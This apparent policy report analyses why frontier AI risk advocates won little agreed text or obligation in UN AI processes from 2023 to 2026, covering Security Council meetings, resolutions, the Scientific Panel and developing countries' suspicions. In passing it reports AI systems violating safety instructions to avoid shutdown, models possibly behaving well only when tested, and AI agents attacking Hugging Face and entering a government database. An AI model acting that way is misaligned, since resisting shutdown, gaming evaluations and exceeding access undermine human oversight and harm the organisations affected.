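# Why frontier AI risk advocates won little ground in United Nations AI processes

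## The UN bodies, the advocates and their demands

Since 2023 a loose group of governments, scientists and non-governmental organisations has pressed the United Nations to treat the most capable AI systems as a possible source of catastrophe and to make international rules for them. By the end of 2026 these advocates had won a good deal of attention, most of it that year. In the opening week of the 2026 General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to a UN News count in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But the advocates had won little in negotiated text and commitments. No UN text obliges a company that builds such systems to do anything, and governments have agreed on very little wording about catastrophe.

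### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. The newest models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are an example. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is now far behind it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, found in its preliminary report that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Any UN rule for frontier AI would therefore fall mainly on firms from those two countries.

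Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, through misuse or through the AI system's own behaviour. The usual example is someone with little training in biology who uses a model to engineer a pandemic that kills millions. Much of the AI harm that diplomats discuss falls outside this definition. In July 2026 Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and co-chair of the expert panel, told a UN meeting about a 14-year-old boy who died after months of conversation with a chatbot, as UN Geneva reported in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. That harm is terrible, but it is a different kind of problem and calls for different rules.

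Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. For example, a system could copy itself to computers its developers cannot reach and keep running there after they try to switch it off. Researchers have so far observed a precursor to this. The Panel reported that, in laboratory settings, AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Some advocates use the phrase more loosely. After AI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an OpenAI test run in the summer of 2026, Aguirre wrote in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) that the companies "have already lost control of their products".

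### What the UN can and cannot do

The General Assembly consists of all 193 member states, with one vote each. Under the UN Charter it can discuss almost any subject and recommend what states should do. It also sets the UN's budget and can create new UN bodies. Its resolutions on AI do not bind states, so a government can vote for one and then ignore it without breaking any law. Six main committees, each made up of all member states, prepare most resolutions. The First Committee deals with disarmament, the Second with economic development and the Third with human rights, so several committees can take up the same technology at once. The Assembly can also consider a text in its full meeting without sending it to a committee first.

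The General Assembly adopts many texts by consensus, meaning without a vote, when no delegation objects strongly enough to call for one. Delegations have forced votes on AI, however. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States, Russia, Burundi, Israel and North Korea voted against a 2025 resolution on military AI. The resolution still passed. A majority can adopt a text over the objections of powerful states, but it cannot make them comply.

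The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, and it could in principle order states to restrain AI developers if it judged that the technology threatened international peace. But it has only 15 seats, and any one of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision. Chinese and American companies lead the field, so both leading countries hold a veto. Members and invited guests gave speeches on frontier AI at Council meetings in July 2023, September 2025, and September and November 2026, but none of these meetings imposed obligations on developers.

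The remaining option is a treaty. The Assembly can start negotiations and adopt the finished text, but only the states that ratify it take on duties, and they must then impose those duties on companies through their own laws. The UN Secretary-General can convene meetings, appoint advisers and make appeals, but cannot legislate.

### The AI processes in date order

In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres formed the High-Level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), a group of experts who served in a personal capacity. *Governing AI for Humanity*, its final report of September 2024, made recommendations that included a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue and an exchange for technical standards. The Advisory Body also made a case for working through the UN. It found that seven countries had joined all seven of the prominent non-UN AI initiatives it examined, while 118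 countries, mostly developing ones, had joined none.

Meanwhile, the Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI. The United States led the first, resolution 78/265 of 21 March 2024, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. More than 120 states backed it, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *UN General Assembly Adopts Historic Resolution for Safe, Trustworthy AI*. China led the second, resolution 78/311 of 1 July 2024, on capacity-building, which means helping countries get the computing power, data, skills and institutions they need to build, use and govern AI.

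On 22 September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. In it they decided to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, both proposed by the Advisory Body. The General Assembly settled the details on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325, which governs both bodies, without a vote.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gave the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) 40 members with three-year terms. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The Panel assesses existing research and publishes a yearly report that must be useful to policymakers without prescribing policy. Bengio and Ressa co-chair the Panel. It released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first full report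 in 2027.

The other new body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. One of its four themes was safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the others were AI's opportunities and implications, the divides between countries, and human rights (United Nations, 2026). Its two co-chairs write a summary, which delegations do not negotiate line by line. The second session, in New York in May 2027, carries more weight because its co-chairs are to consult governments and agree "common understandings" on priorities, which then feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Global Dialogue continue on their present terms.

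Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, a limit the Assembly set in resolution 79/325. Military AI, including autonomous weapons, has separate negotiations. Guterres complained of this division when he opened the Geneva meeting, saying "AI does not respect that line."

### Who the advocates were

Britain was the first government to act. In July 2023, as president of the Security Council for the month, it convened the Council's first meeting on AI, and that November it hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The summit took place outside the UN, but it led to a review that the UN could draw on. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) explains that the nations present mandated this recurring review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, and that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel.

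Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who chairs that review, became the advocates' best-known scientist. He briefed the Security Council in September 2025 (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*) and again a year later. His position is slightly awkward because he publicly argues for international agreements on AI while co-chairing a UN panel that may not recommend any.

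Several non-governmental organisations did the sustained advocacy. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 and with Anthony Aguirre as its president, campaigns against extreme risks from technology. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, in Geneva, works closer to the negotiations, with diplomats and UN staff. AI Safety Connect holds meetings alongside the General Assembly.

According to the news summary *Global Call for Binding AI Red Lines by 2026*, three more organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, during the Assembly's opening week: the French safety centre CeSIA, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. More than 200 people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates, two former heads of state and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers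 call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

A year later, on 21 September 2026, a second group of governments signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories were leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Norway and Finland led the call, which the President of the Republic of Finland published. The first list of signatories included Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not Britain.

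The advocates agreed that the danger was real but disagreed widely about how to respond. The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI outright, a position it sets out in its public appeal, *Superintelligent AI*. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call wanted testing, reporting and an exploratory look at a new institution. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a response to the leaders, the Future of Life Institute's policy director welcomed "excellent first steps" and asked for immediate pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems (Brakel, 2026).

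They also differed over whom to address. That same week, Aguirre demanded that "every country" use its own law to require licences before development and release, make executives criminally liable, and exclude unsafe companies from its market. A government could accept all of these demands without raising them at the UN.

The advocates also disagreed about the AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed the Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026 alongside Bengio. Judging from Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman's requests for common standards and fast incident reporting were much like Bengio's. Aguirre, however, thought these same companies "cannot be trusted to self-regulate". A diplomat asking what the frontier-risk camp wanted could have received quite different answers on the same day.

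### What they asked for

Five demands recur across the advocates' statements from 2023 to 2026. They start with one that would require almost nothing of a government and end with one that would require it to give up some sovereignty.

The most modest demand was recognition, meaning a sentence in an agreed UN text that names catastrophic risk or loss of control as a concern. Such a sentence would have mattered because delegations build new texts largely from agreed language, which is wording from earlier texts that nobody needs to argue for again. One accepted sentence about loss of control would have made the next one easier to get. It might cover the risks Bengio raised with the Security Council in 2026, which were catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control.

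Advocates also wanted a scientific assessment body. The usual model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gives governments a common account of the evidence before they negotiate. The Advisory Body's proposed version would have issued extra reports whenever new risks emerged. The Scientific Panel that the Assembly created in 2025 follows the idea fairly closely.

Red lines are uses or behaviours of AI that states would agree to ban. One example is a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which Amodei proposed to the Security Council as a narrow agreement that every country could support. The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to reach an agreement "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. As that deadline approached, a coalition that included CeSIA and The Future Society narrowed its request. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement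 on RSI 2026* (2026), the coalition asked governments first of all to limit recursive self-improvement, at a threshold that independent parties could verify.

Advocates also asked for common testing and incident reporting. The Scientific Panel's preliminary report explains why common testing is needed. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts see mainly the results that developers choose to share. Some models may also recognise when they are being tested, and could behave well only for the test. Shared methods would let a country that builds no frontier models judge the ones it imports. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) put a "Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework" first among the outcomes it proposed for the Dialogue. Bengio asked for a common definition of incidents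 and a shared way to report them, since without the definition two governments could accurately record the same events and still count different numbers of incidents.

The last demand was for an international body with powers to set standards or verify compliance, but the wording varied a lot. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. Three days later, the organisations behind the AI Safety Connect statement asked for negotiations on such an authority "now". Guterres, whose term ends in December 2026, made a related proposal on 23 November at an AI safety summit in Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged states to develop a multilateral framework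 for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The differences in wording matter because an institution that governments are still exploring has no inspectors. A promise to explore was roughly what sympathetic governments would sign, while the campaigners thought the danger required immediate negotiations.

### Five explanations for the shortfall

There are five explanations for why so little of this reached agreed text. One is that developing countries, which negotiate at the UN largely through the Group of 77 and China, saw the agenda as a Western or industry one and distrusted it. Another is that the UN puts development and human rights first, so it has treated AI from the start as a question of access and fairness. A third is procedural, in that states draft texts by consensus and the new bodies have narrow mandates. Some observers instead emphasize the role of the United States,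 which went from sponsoring the first AI resolution in 2024 to rejecting global AI governance in 2025. The last is that the advocates had few backers and the science behind their warnings was unsettled.

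## What the advocates gained and did not gain, 2023 to 2026

Suppose a scientist warns the Security Council that people may lose control of AI systems, and the meeting ends without a decision. He has had some influence, because he was invited and 15 governments listened. But no government has agreed with him in writing, and no company has to change anything.

Advocates can have four levels of influence at the UN: access (who gets to speak), agenda (what members discuss), text (the wording governments agree on) and obligation (what somebody then has to do). Governments usually give up more at each successive level. They give up almost nothing by inviting a speaker, while an obligation could cost one of their largest companies a great deal of money.

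The table scores the advocates' five demands at the end of 2024, the end of 2025 and the start of December 2026, in that order. For access, "yes" means that someone made the demand plainly in an official UN meeting, and "part" means that people made it vaguely or outside such a meeting. For agenda, "yes" means that governments or a UN body gave the subject its own meeting or negotiation, and "part" means that it came up under another heading. For text, "yes" means that the wording meets the demand, and "part" means that the wording is weaker or only related. For obligation, "part" means that only the UN's own experts took on duties. A demand keeps the highest score it has reached. The scores are judgements, and a stricter scorer could lower a few.

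| Demand | Access | Agenda | Text | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of catastrophic risk | part, yes, yes | part, part, yes | no, no, no | none sought |
| Scientific assessment body | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes | part, yes, yes | no, part, part |
| Red lines | no, part, yes | no, no, part | part, part, part | no, no, no |
| Common testing and incident reporting | part, part, yes | part, part, part | part, part, part | no, no, no |
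| International body with powers | yes, yes, yes | part, part, part | no, no, no | no, no, no |

Four scores rose between the end of 2025 and December 2026, all of them for access or agenda. Scores for agreed text rose only once in the two years from the end of 2024, in August 2025, when the General Assembly settled the terms of the Scientific Panel. They did not rise in 2026, when attention rose fastest. The last row covers an international body. Speakers have asked for one since the Security Council's first meeting on AI in 2023, but governments have still not put the idea into an agreed text.

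### Four meetings of the Security Council

The Council's presidency rotates every month, and the government that holds it can pick a topic and invite guests. Each guest list therefore shows whom that government wanted the other members to hear.

Britain convened the first UN Security Council meeting on the "opportunities and risks" of AI for peace and security on 18 July 2023. Foreign Secretary James Cleverly chaired it, and China's delegate said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Guterres, one of the briefers, welcomed calls from some states for a new UN entity to monitor and help govern AI. This proposal was already close to the advocates' most ambitious demand.

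The second meeting helped the advocates less, partly because a government that invites experts on AI risk can also invite experts who think the risk is exaggerated. The United States convened the meeting on 19 December 2024, with Secretary of State Antony Blinken in the chair. Besides Guterres, the briefers were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who asked for public investment and a multilateral research institute, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun told the Council there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024), though he expected AI to surpass human intellectual abilities eventually. Many delegates spoke about human control, but mostly meant control over weapons. Russia objected to the Council discussing AI as a subject of its own.

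South Korea convened the third meeting on 24 September 2025, and its president, Lee Jae Myung, presided. Bengio, this time a briefer, told the Council that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to design systems that would always follow instructions. He listed loss of human control among the dangers, according to the meeting summary in the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. The British speaker similarly said that superintelligence was "on the horizon", according to the UK government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*.

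Loss of control was only one of many worries raised that afternoon, though, and most of the debate was about other subjects. Yejin Choi of Stanford, the other expert, argued for smaller models that more countries could build, and said that "access must be the north star". Leaders from Slovenia and Pakistan talked about AI in current wars, and several African ministers talked about how little computing power their continent has. Guterres asked for a binding ban on autonomous weapons by 2026.

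France convened the fourth meeting, on 23 September 2026, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that the meeting belonged in the Council because AI spreads expertise in cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

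The subject was also no longer hypothetical. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had, by the company's own count, taken about 17,600 actions over five days during the attack on Hugging Face. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

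Bengio told the Council that the agents had done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human", and called for licences for frontier AI. Amodei said that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", and Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) put that line near the top. The other two briefers were Altman and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. Although AI agents had attacked his company, Delangue warned against fear-based stories and science-fiction imagery. Xinhua reported that he saw the biggest risk as the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted more open-source AI, which would spread powerful models more widely, a prospect that often worries people who fear catastrophic misuse.

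The governments were also divided. Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Barrot urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Britain wanted transparency from the companies. Russia agreed that humans must keep control of AI but wanted each state to decide on its own controls, so a delegate who calls for "human control" may be arguing against international rules. China asked for equal weight on development and security, and the United States rejected a pause.

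None of the first three meetings led the Council to adopt a text on frontier AI. Security Council Report, an organisation that tracks the Council's work, lists two meeting records and one presidential statement as the Council's documents on AI up to August 2025 in its *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*. A presidential statement is a non-binding text that all 15 members accept. Switzerland drafted this one in October 2024, and it concerned science and technology in general. After the third meeting, the closest thing to an outcome was a joint statement on 31 December 2025 from only four members. Slovenia initiated it and France, Denmark and Greece supported it, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Xinhua's reports on the fourth meeting describe the speakers' proposals and mention no adopted text.

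In September 2026 the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) criticised the Council for debating AI repeatedly without any systematic way to draw on technical expertise, and judged that the permanent members were too divided to create a formal body for the purpose. The Council took one small step on 18 November, when its informal expert group on technology, peace and security met for the first time, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The group's informal status is consistent with the NYU paper's judgment, and its subject is technology in general rather than AI specifically.

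### The speeches of September 2026

The General Assembly's opening week gives a broader measure of the agenda, because nearly every member speaks. Closing the 2026 general debate, Assembly President Khalilur Rahman said that 128 delegations had raised AI, compared with only five in 2022. There were 194 speakers. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) reported that more delegations talked about AI than about climate change or human rights. UN News counted 135 leaders rather than 128 delegations, but the rise is large by either count.

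But leaders who mentioned AI were not necessarily talking about catastrophic risk. Rahman said that questions of "control, accountability and equitable access" were prominent. Accountability and access are mostly separate from catastrophic risk. "Control" could refer to it, since AI safety researchers use the word to mean the ability to switch a system off, but a finance minister from a poor country may use it to mean ownership by a handful of foreign companies. Rahman seems to have often heard the second meaning. He concluded that governance must respond to developing countries and avoid a divide in which a few countries and companies control the technologies that shape everyone's future.

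So at most 128 delegations raised catastrophic risk in the debate, and the true number may be far lower. Signatures are a harder test of support, and leaders or ministers from only 20 countries signed the Finnish and Norwegian call.

Guterres, at least, was explicit about the danger. Days before the session, he named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. In his speech on 22 September, he asked for a multilateral framework on AI risks, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported, and he would call for it again in Barbados. A Secretary-General can raise a subject with every government but cannot make them include it in the texts they agree on.

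### What the agreed texts contain

In March 2024, the Assembly first agreed on a description of AI's risks, in resolution 78/265. The draft it adopted, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), says in one long sentence that badly designed or misused AI could hold back sustainable development, widen digital divides, reinforce bias, lead to discrimination, damage the reliability of information and undercut human rights. The sentence mentions "accidents" and "malicious actors" only at the very end. Those words could cover an engineered pandemic or an escaped AI system, but nothing in the sentence suggests either. The American delegate who introduced the draft spoke of AI's existential challenges, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting, but the draft's list of risks contains no such phrase.

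Resolution 78/265 also promotes "human oversight", which sounds closer to what the advocates wanted, but the drafters' example was the review of automated decisions. If software rejects someone's application for a loan or a visa, a person should be able to reconsider the case. That rule is sensible, but it would do nothing about a system that copies itself to another computer. This was slightly awkward for the advocates, because diplomats already had agreed language about human control that addressed a different problem.

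The same resolution gave the advocates more on other demands than one might expect. The Assembly encouraged states to promote testing for risks "prior to the deployment and use" of AI systems, and to let users and third parties report AI incidents. It also came close to a red line by calling on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. Red lines and testing score "part" for text from 2024 onwards because of these passages. But the passages are weak. The testing passage applies "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities. The reporting passage covers reports from users and third parties, although the developer is usually the first to know that something has gone wrong. And a red line based on human rights law would not obviously forbid a company from building a system that it cannot control.

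The Assembly's second AI resolution of 2024, 78/311, had a different purpose. It was titled "Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence", and nobody proposed it as an answer to catastrophic risk. The Global Digital Compact was valuable to the advocates mainly for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Guterres told the Security Council that the Compact also asked for options for financing AI capabilities in the countries that need them most. He called it the first universally endorsed framework on AI governance, but no developer took on a duty under it.

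The experts on the UN's AI Advisory Body did not speak for governments, so they could be franker than governments were. In their final report of September 2024, they wrote that no one understood AI's inner workings "enough to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution". This comes closer to describing loss of control than anything in resolution 79/325, which the General Assembly adopted the following year. The rest of the report's summary of risks is broad, ranging from biased systems and surveillance to disinformation, autonomous weapons and AI's energy use.

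The experts also decided not to recommend an international AI agency at that time. Instead, they proposed a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to work as "glue" between the other initiatives. Guterres had welcomed the idea of a new UN entity in 2023, but a year later his own expert group advised governments to start with something much smaller. This hurt the advocates' largest demand, and delegates who opposed an agency could now quote the UN's experts.

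Governments cut back some of the Advisory Body's more modest proposals when they wrote resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The experts had suggested that states use the policy dialogue to voluntarily share AI incidents that overwhelmed their own agencies, but the resolution does not mention incidents. The experts had also thought that one of their two yearly dialogues might concentrate on risks. Governments agreed to a single annual dialogue with two overall purposes, to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. Under those purposes the resolution lists seven topics, with "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI first and "robust human oversight" sixth. It does not contain the terms "catastrophic" or "loss of control".

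The resolution imposes real duties only on candidates for the Scientific Panel, who must disclose their financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest and commit to taking a substantial part in the panel's work. They are the only people for whom the Assembly used the word "requires", and it gave them no right to see a company's models or test results. The table marks obligation as "part" because of these duties.

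Still, the Panel may prove more useful than its terms suggest. The Assembly did not adopt the Advisory Body's idea of extra reports on new risks, but it allowed the Panel to publish "thematic briefs" where it thinks them necessary. As the Assembly opened in September 2026, the Panel published a brief on the risks of misaligned AI agents, which covered the attack on Hugging Face. The Panel could therefore write about loss of control within weeks, even though the resolution omits the subject.

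### The Co-Chairs' Summary of July 2026

The first Global Dialogue gave governments a new chance to say what they agreed on, with the Panel's preliminary report in front of them. The conditions looked good for the advocates. The day before it opened, UN News published a story with "catastrophic harm" in the headline, which Global Issues carried as *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Guterres told the meeting that his priorities were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that reports on UN meetings. The second day included a session of almost three hours on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, transcribed in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports delegations from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers.

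Afterwards the two co-chairs listed four "areas of emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. The first was that AI holds promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build real capacity. The second was the divides in computing power, data and skills, and the third was the need to respect human rights and protect children in particular. The fourth was that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and that the UN is a good place to meet. None of the four areas includes catastrophic risk, loss of control, red lines or testing before release.

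The omission is more telling because delegations did not negotiate this summary, so no hostile government could have struck out a sentence. The two people who wrote it had listened for two days and were free to report what they had heard, and they did not think the room was converging on catastrophic risk. An outside account, Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), similarly described the Dialogue as a discussion of the risks from the widening technological gap between the AI superpowers and other countries.

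The co-chairs have a reasonable defence, because the Dialogue took place in early July, before the attack on Hugging Face later that month. They might have written a different summary in October.

### Whether the advocates failed

The case that the advocates failed on what matters most rests on the two right-hand columns of the table. The strongest evidence is the row of three "no" scores for recognition. After three years, the advocates had not secured even an agreed sentence about catastrophic risk, which would have cost companies nothing and bound no government. A general inability to agree on AI at the UN does not explain this, because the General Assembly adopted both 78/265 and 79/325 without a vote. Governments that disagree on a great deal were able to agree on wording about bias, development, privacy and digital divides.

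Attention to AI may not fix this, and could even make things harder. If 128 delegations care about AI, each will want its own concerns in the next text, and many care most about access to computing power or about jobs.

The opposing case is that this verdict is out of date, or at least premature. Almost everything that favours the advocates happened between July and November 2026, and UN texts take longer than that to produce. The Scientific Panel published its first findings 22 months after the Advisory Body recommended creating it. Three months after that recommendation, the Panel had been promised but did not yet exist. At the start of December 2026, less than three months had passed since the Council's September meeting on loss of control.

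The NYU paper *Aware but Unwired* gives another reason not to dismiss the talk. It argues that when states repeat an idea in Council debates, Assembly resolutions and UN reports, the opposite position becomes harder to defend, and the idea may eventually become part of customary law or a treaty. Its example is "meaningful human control".

That example also shows how slow the process can be. Government experts have met on autonomous weapons since 2016, and Guterres repeatedly asked for a binding ban by 2026. Global Issues reported that around 100 countries pushed in Geneva in November 2026 to start negotiating one, but fell short. That was about five times as many governments as signed the frontier AI call, and the weapons effort had a ten-year head start. Repetition had made human control over weapons a familiar idea, but it had not produced a treaty. Frontier AI may be easier in one respect,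 since the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Council for common standards.

The advocates may also get some of what they wanted outside the UN. In the week of the 2026 general debate, the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, which the NYU Center on International Cooperation listed separately from the UN's processes. If the two countries with the leading developers begin to tell each other about serious incidents, part of what Bengio asked for will happen without further progress at the UN.

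As of early December 2026, the advocates had therefore still won little ground in UN texts or obligations. They had also won little on the agenda until 23 September, when the Security Council held a meeting specifically on loss of control. The next scheduled chance to get the issue into a UN text is the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

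## Developing countries' distrust of a Western or industry agenda

Most UN members build no frontier AI. When a rich country, or a company based in one, tells them that the technology may be too dangerous to develop freely, they have reason to ask who gains from the warning. One explanation for the advocates' poor results is that many developing countries concluded that rich countries and their companies would gain.

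People often conflate three suspicions about warnings of frontier AI risk: that rich states might use talk of catastrophe to keep advanced technology for themselves, that safety rules might protect the leading AI companies from competitors, and that the warnings might draw attention away from harm that AI already does. These suspicions call for different replies. A fund for computing power might reassure a minister who worries about access, but it would not reassure one who thinks OpenAI is writing its own rules.

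### Safety as a reason to restrict access

Pakistan has expressed the worry about access most clearly. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned the Security Council about efforts to pace the frontier, or deliberately slow the development of the most capable models. He said that if a few set the pace and restrictions held everyone else back, existing divides would widen and a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). Pakistan's defence minister had made a similar point in September 2025, saying that AI must not become "a tool of coercion, or technological monopoly", as The Express Tribune's *Pakistan calls for UN-guided AI to ensure global stability* reported.

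The obvious precedent is nuclear technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while every other party promises not to acquire them, and a group of supplier countries restricts exports of equipment that could help to make a bomb. Supporters credit these rules with keeping the number of nuclear states small. Pakistan never joined the treaty and has long faced such export restrictions. Geo News' account of Dar's speech doesn't include a nuclear comparison, but it would be obvious to a Pakistani diplomat.

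In 2022 the United States began imposing export controls on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, citing national security. Other countries can reasonably wonder whether a global safety regime would one day subject them to similar restrictions. As Chatham House pointed out after the first Global Dialogue, many countries have to choose between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download and run. A rule against openly releasing the most capable models might make sense to someone worried about engineered pandemics, but it would also remove the free alternative to paid American services.

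The suspicion is more reasonable for some of the advocates' proposals than for others. A limit on recursive self-improvement would constrain a handful of companies in the United States and China, and Pakistan would lose little from it in the near future, except perhaps some of the benefits of faster progress. Incident reporting would not restrict anyone's access. But licences for frontier models, or agreements on who may buy large amounts of computing power, could work much as Dar feared, especially if the countries that already have the technology wrote the conditions.

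### Rules that suit the leading companies

The worry about competition is that safety rules could be too expensive for smaller developers. If a government required every developer of a powerful model to hire outside testers, run a security team and file regular reports, OpenAI could easily afford to comply, but a start-up in Nairobi might not be able to. The leading companies would then face fewer rivals, and their warnings about their own products would be part of the reason.

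The Security Council's meeting in September 2026 gave sceptics some grounds for distrust. Bengio asked for licences, and Altman asked for common standards, which Xinhua reported would cover measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Developers already design most safety tests, so such a standard could easily begin as one company's internal procedure.

Even so, this accusation is much harder to find in developing countries' own statements than the one about access. The closest example comes from the Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition that campaigns for people in what it calls the Global South. In May 2026 it sent the organisers of the first Global Dialogue a written submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), complaining that debates on AI safety and risk "tend to be dominated by a pro-industry approach".

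The Forum objects that these debates have produced too few binding rules and have let companies get by on voluntary commitments. Its proposals include compulsory risk assessments before anyone deploys a high-risk system, and audits afterwards. These would alarm someone whose main concern was barriers to entry, so the Forum's complaint is nearly the opposite of the worry about competition, although the two sound similar.

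Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was also angry with the companies because he thought they faced too few constraints. Xinhua reported that he told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that a handful of technology firms were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing both the UN and its Scientific Panel. He said failing to regulate them would be "an unforgivable historical omission".

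*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues more broadly that companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set de facto standards that other countries have to follow, while the United States and the European Union shape the regulation. This criticism applies to weak rules as much as to strict ones, and it extends beyond the West, since Baidu is Chinese. Some licensing proposals also come from within developing countries. The paper describes a 2023 Kenyan bill that would require licences for robotics and AI.

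The suspicion that safety rules serve the leading companies is therefore economically plausible, but there is little documented evidence that it explains what developing countries did at the UN. The critics who had addressed the subject mostly wanted the companies to face more regulation.

### Attention taken from present harms

A small delegation may have one diplomat covering all of digital policy. Spending a week negotiating a paragraph on AI systems that escape human control leaves her less time for problems such as software that wrongly cuts off welfare payments. A government can therefore believe that catastrophic risk is real and still resent spending time on it.

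The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* indicates what would compete for time at the first Dialogue. The group asked governments to discuss the working conditions of content moderators, the water and energy that data centres use, election disinformation, sexual deepfakes and languages that AI systems handle badly. Even under the heading of safety, the group wanted developers to publish failure rates by language and gender. It did not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control.

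This silence is weaker evidence than an objection would be. The Alliance did not accuse anyone of distracting the UN, and it even asked for "AI red lines", the phrase the advocates use. But it had different prohibitions in mind. It wanted moratoriums on systems that violate human rights law, such as those used for mass surveillance, so two groups could both campaign for red lines while agreeing on very few of them.

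African governments have made a similar choice collectively. The African Union, which has 55 members, released a continental AI strategy in July 2024. Okolo and Raji explain that it sorts the risks of AI into four groups. Environmental risks include electronic waste and pressure on water supplies. System-level risks cover bias and data protection, and structural risks cover unemployment and the gap in access to AI. Risks to African values include disinformation and the loss of native knowledge. An engineered pandemic would not fit easily into any of these groups. However, the strategy is more than two years old and was released well before the attack on Hugging Face.

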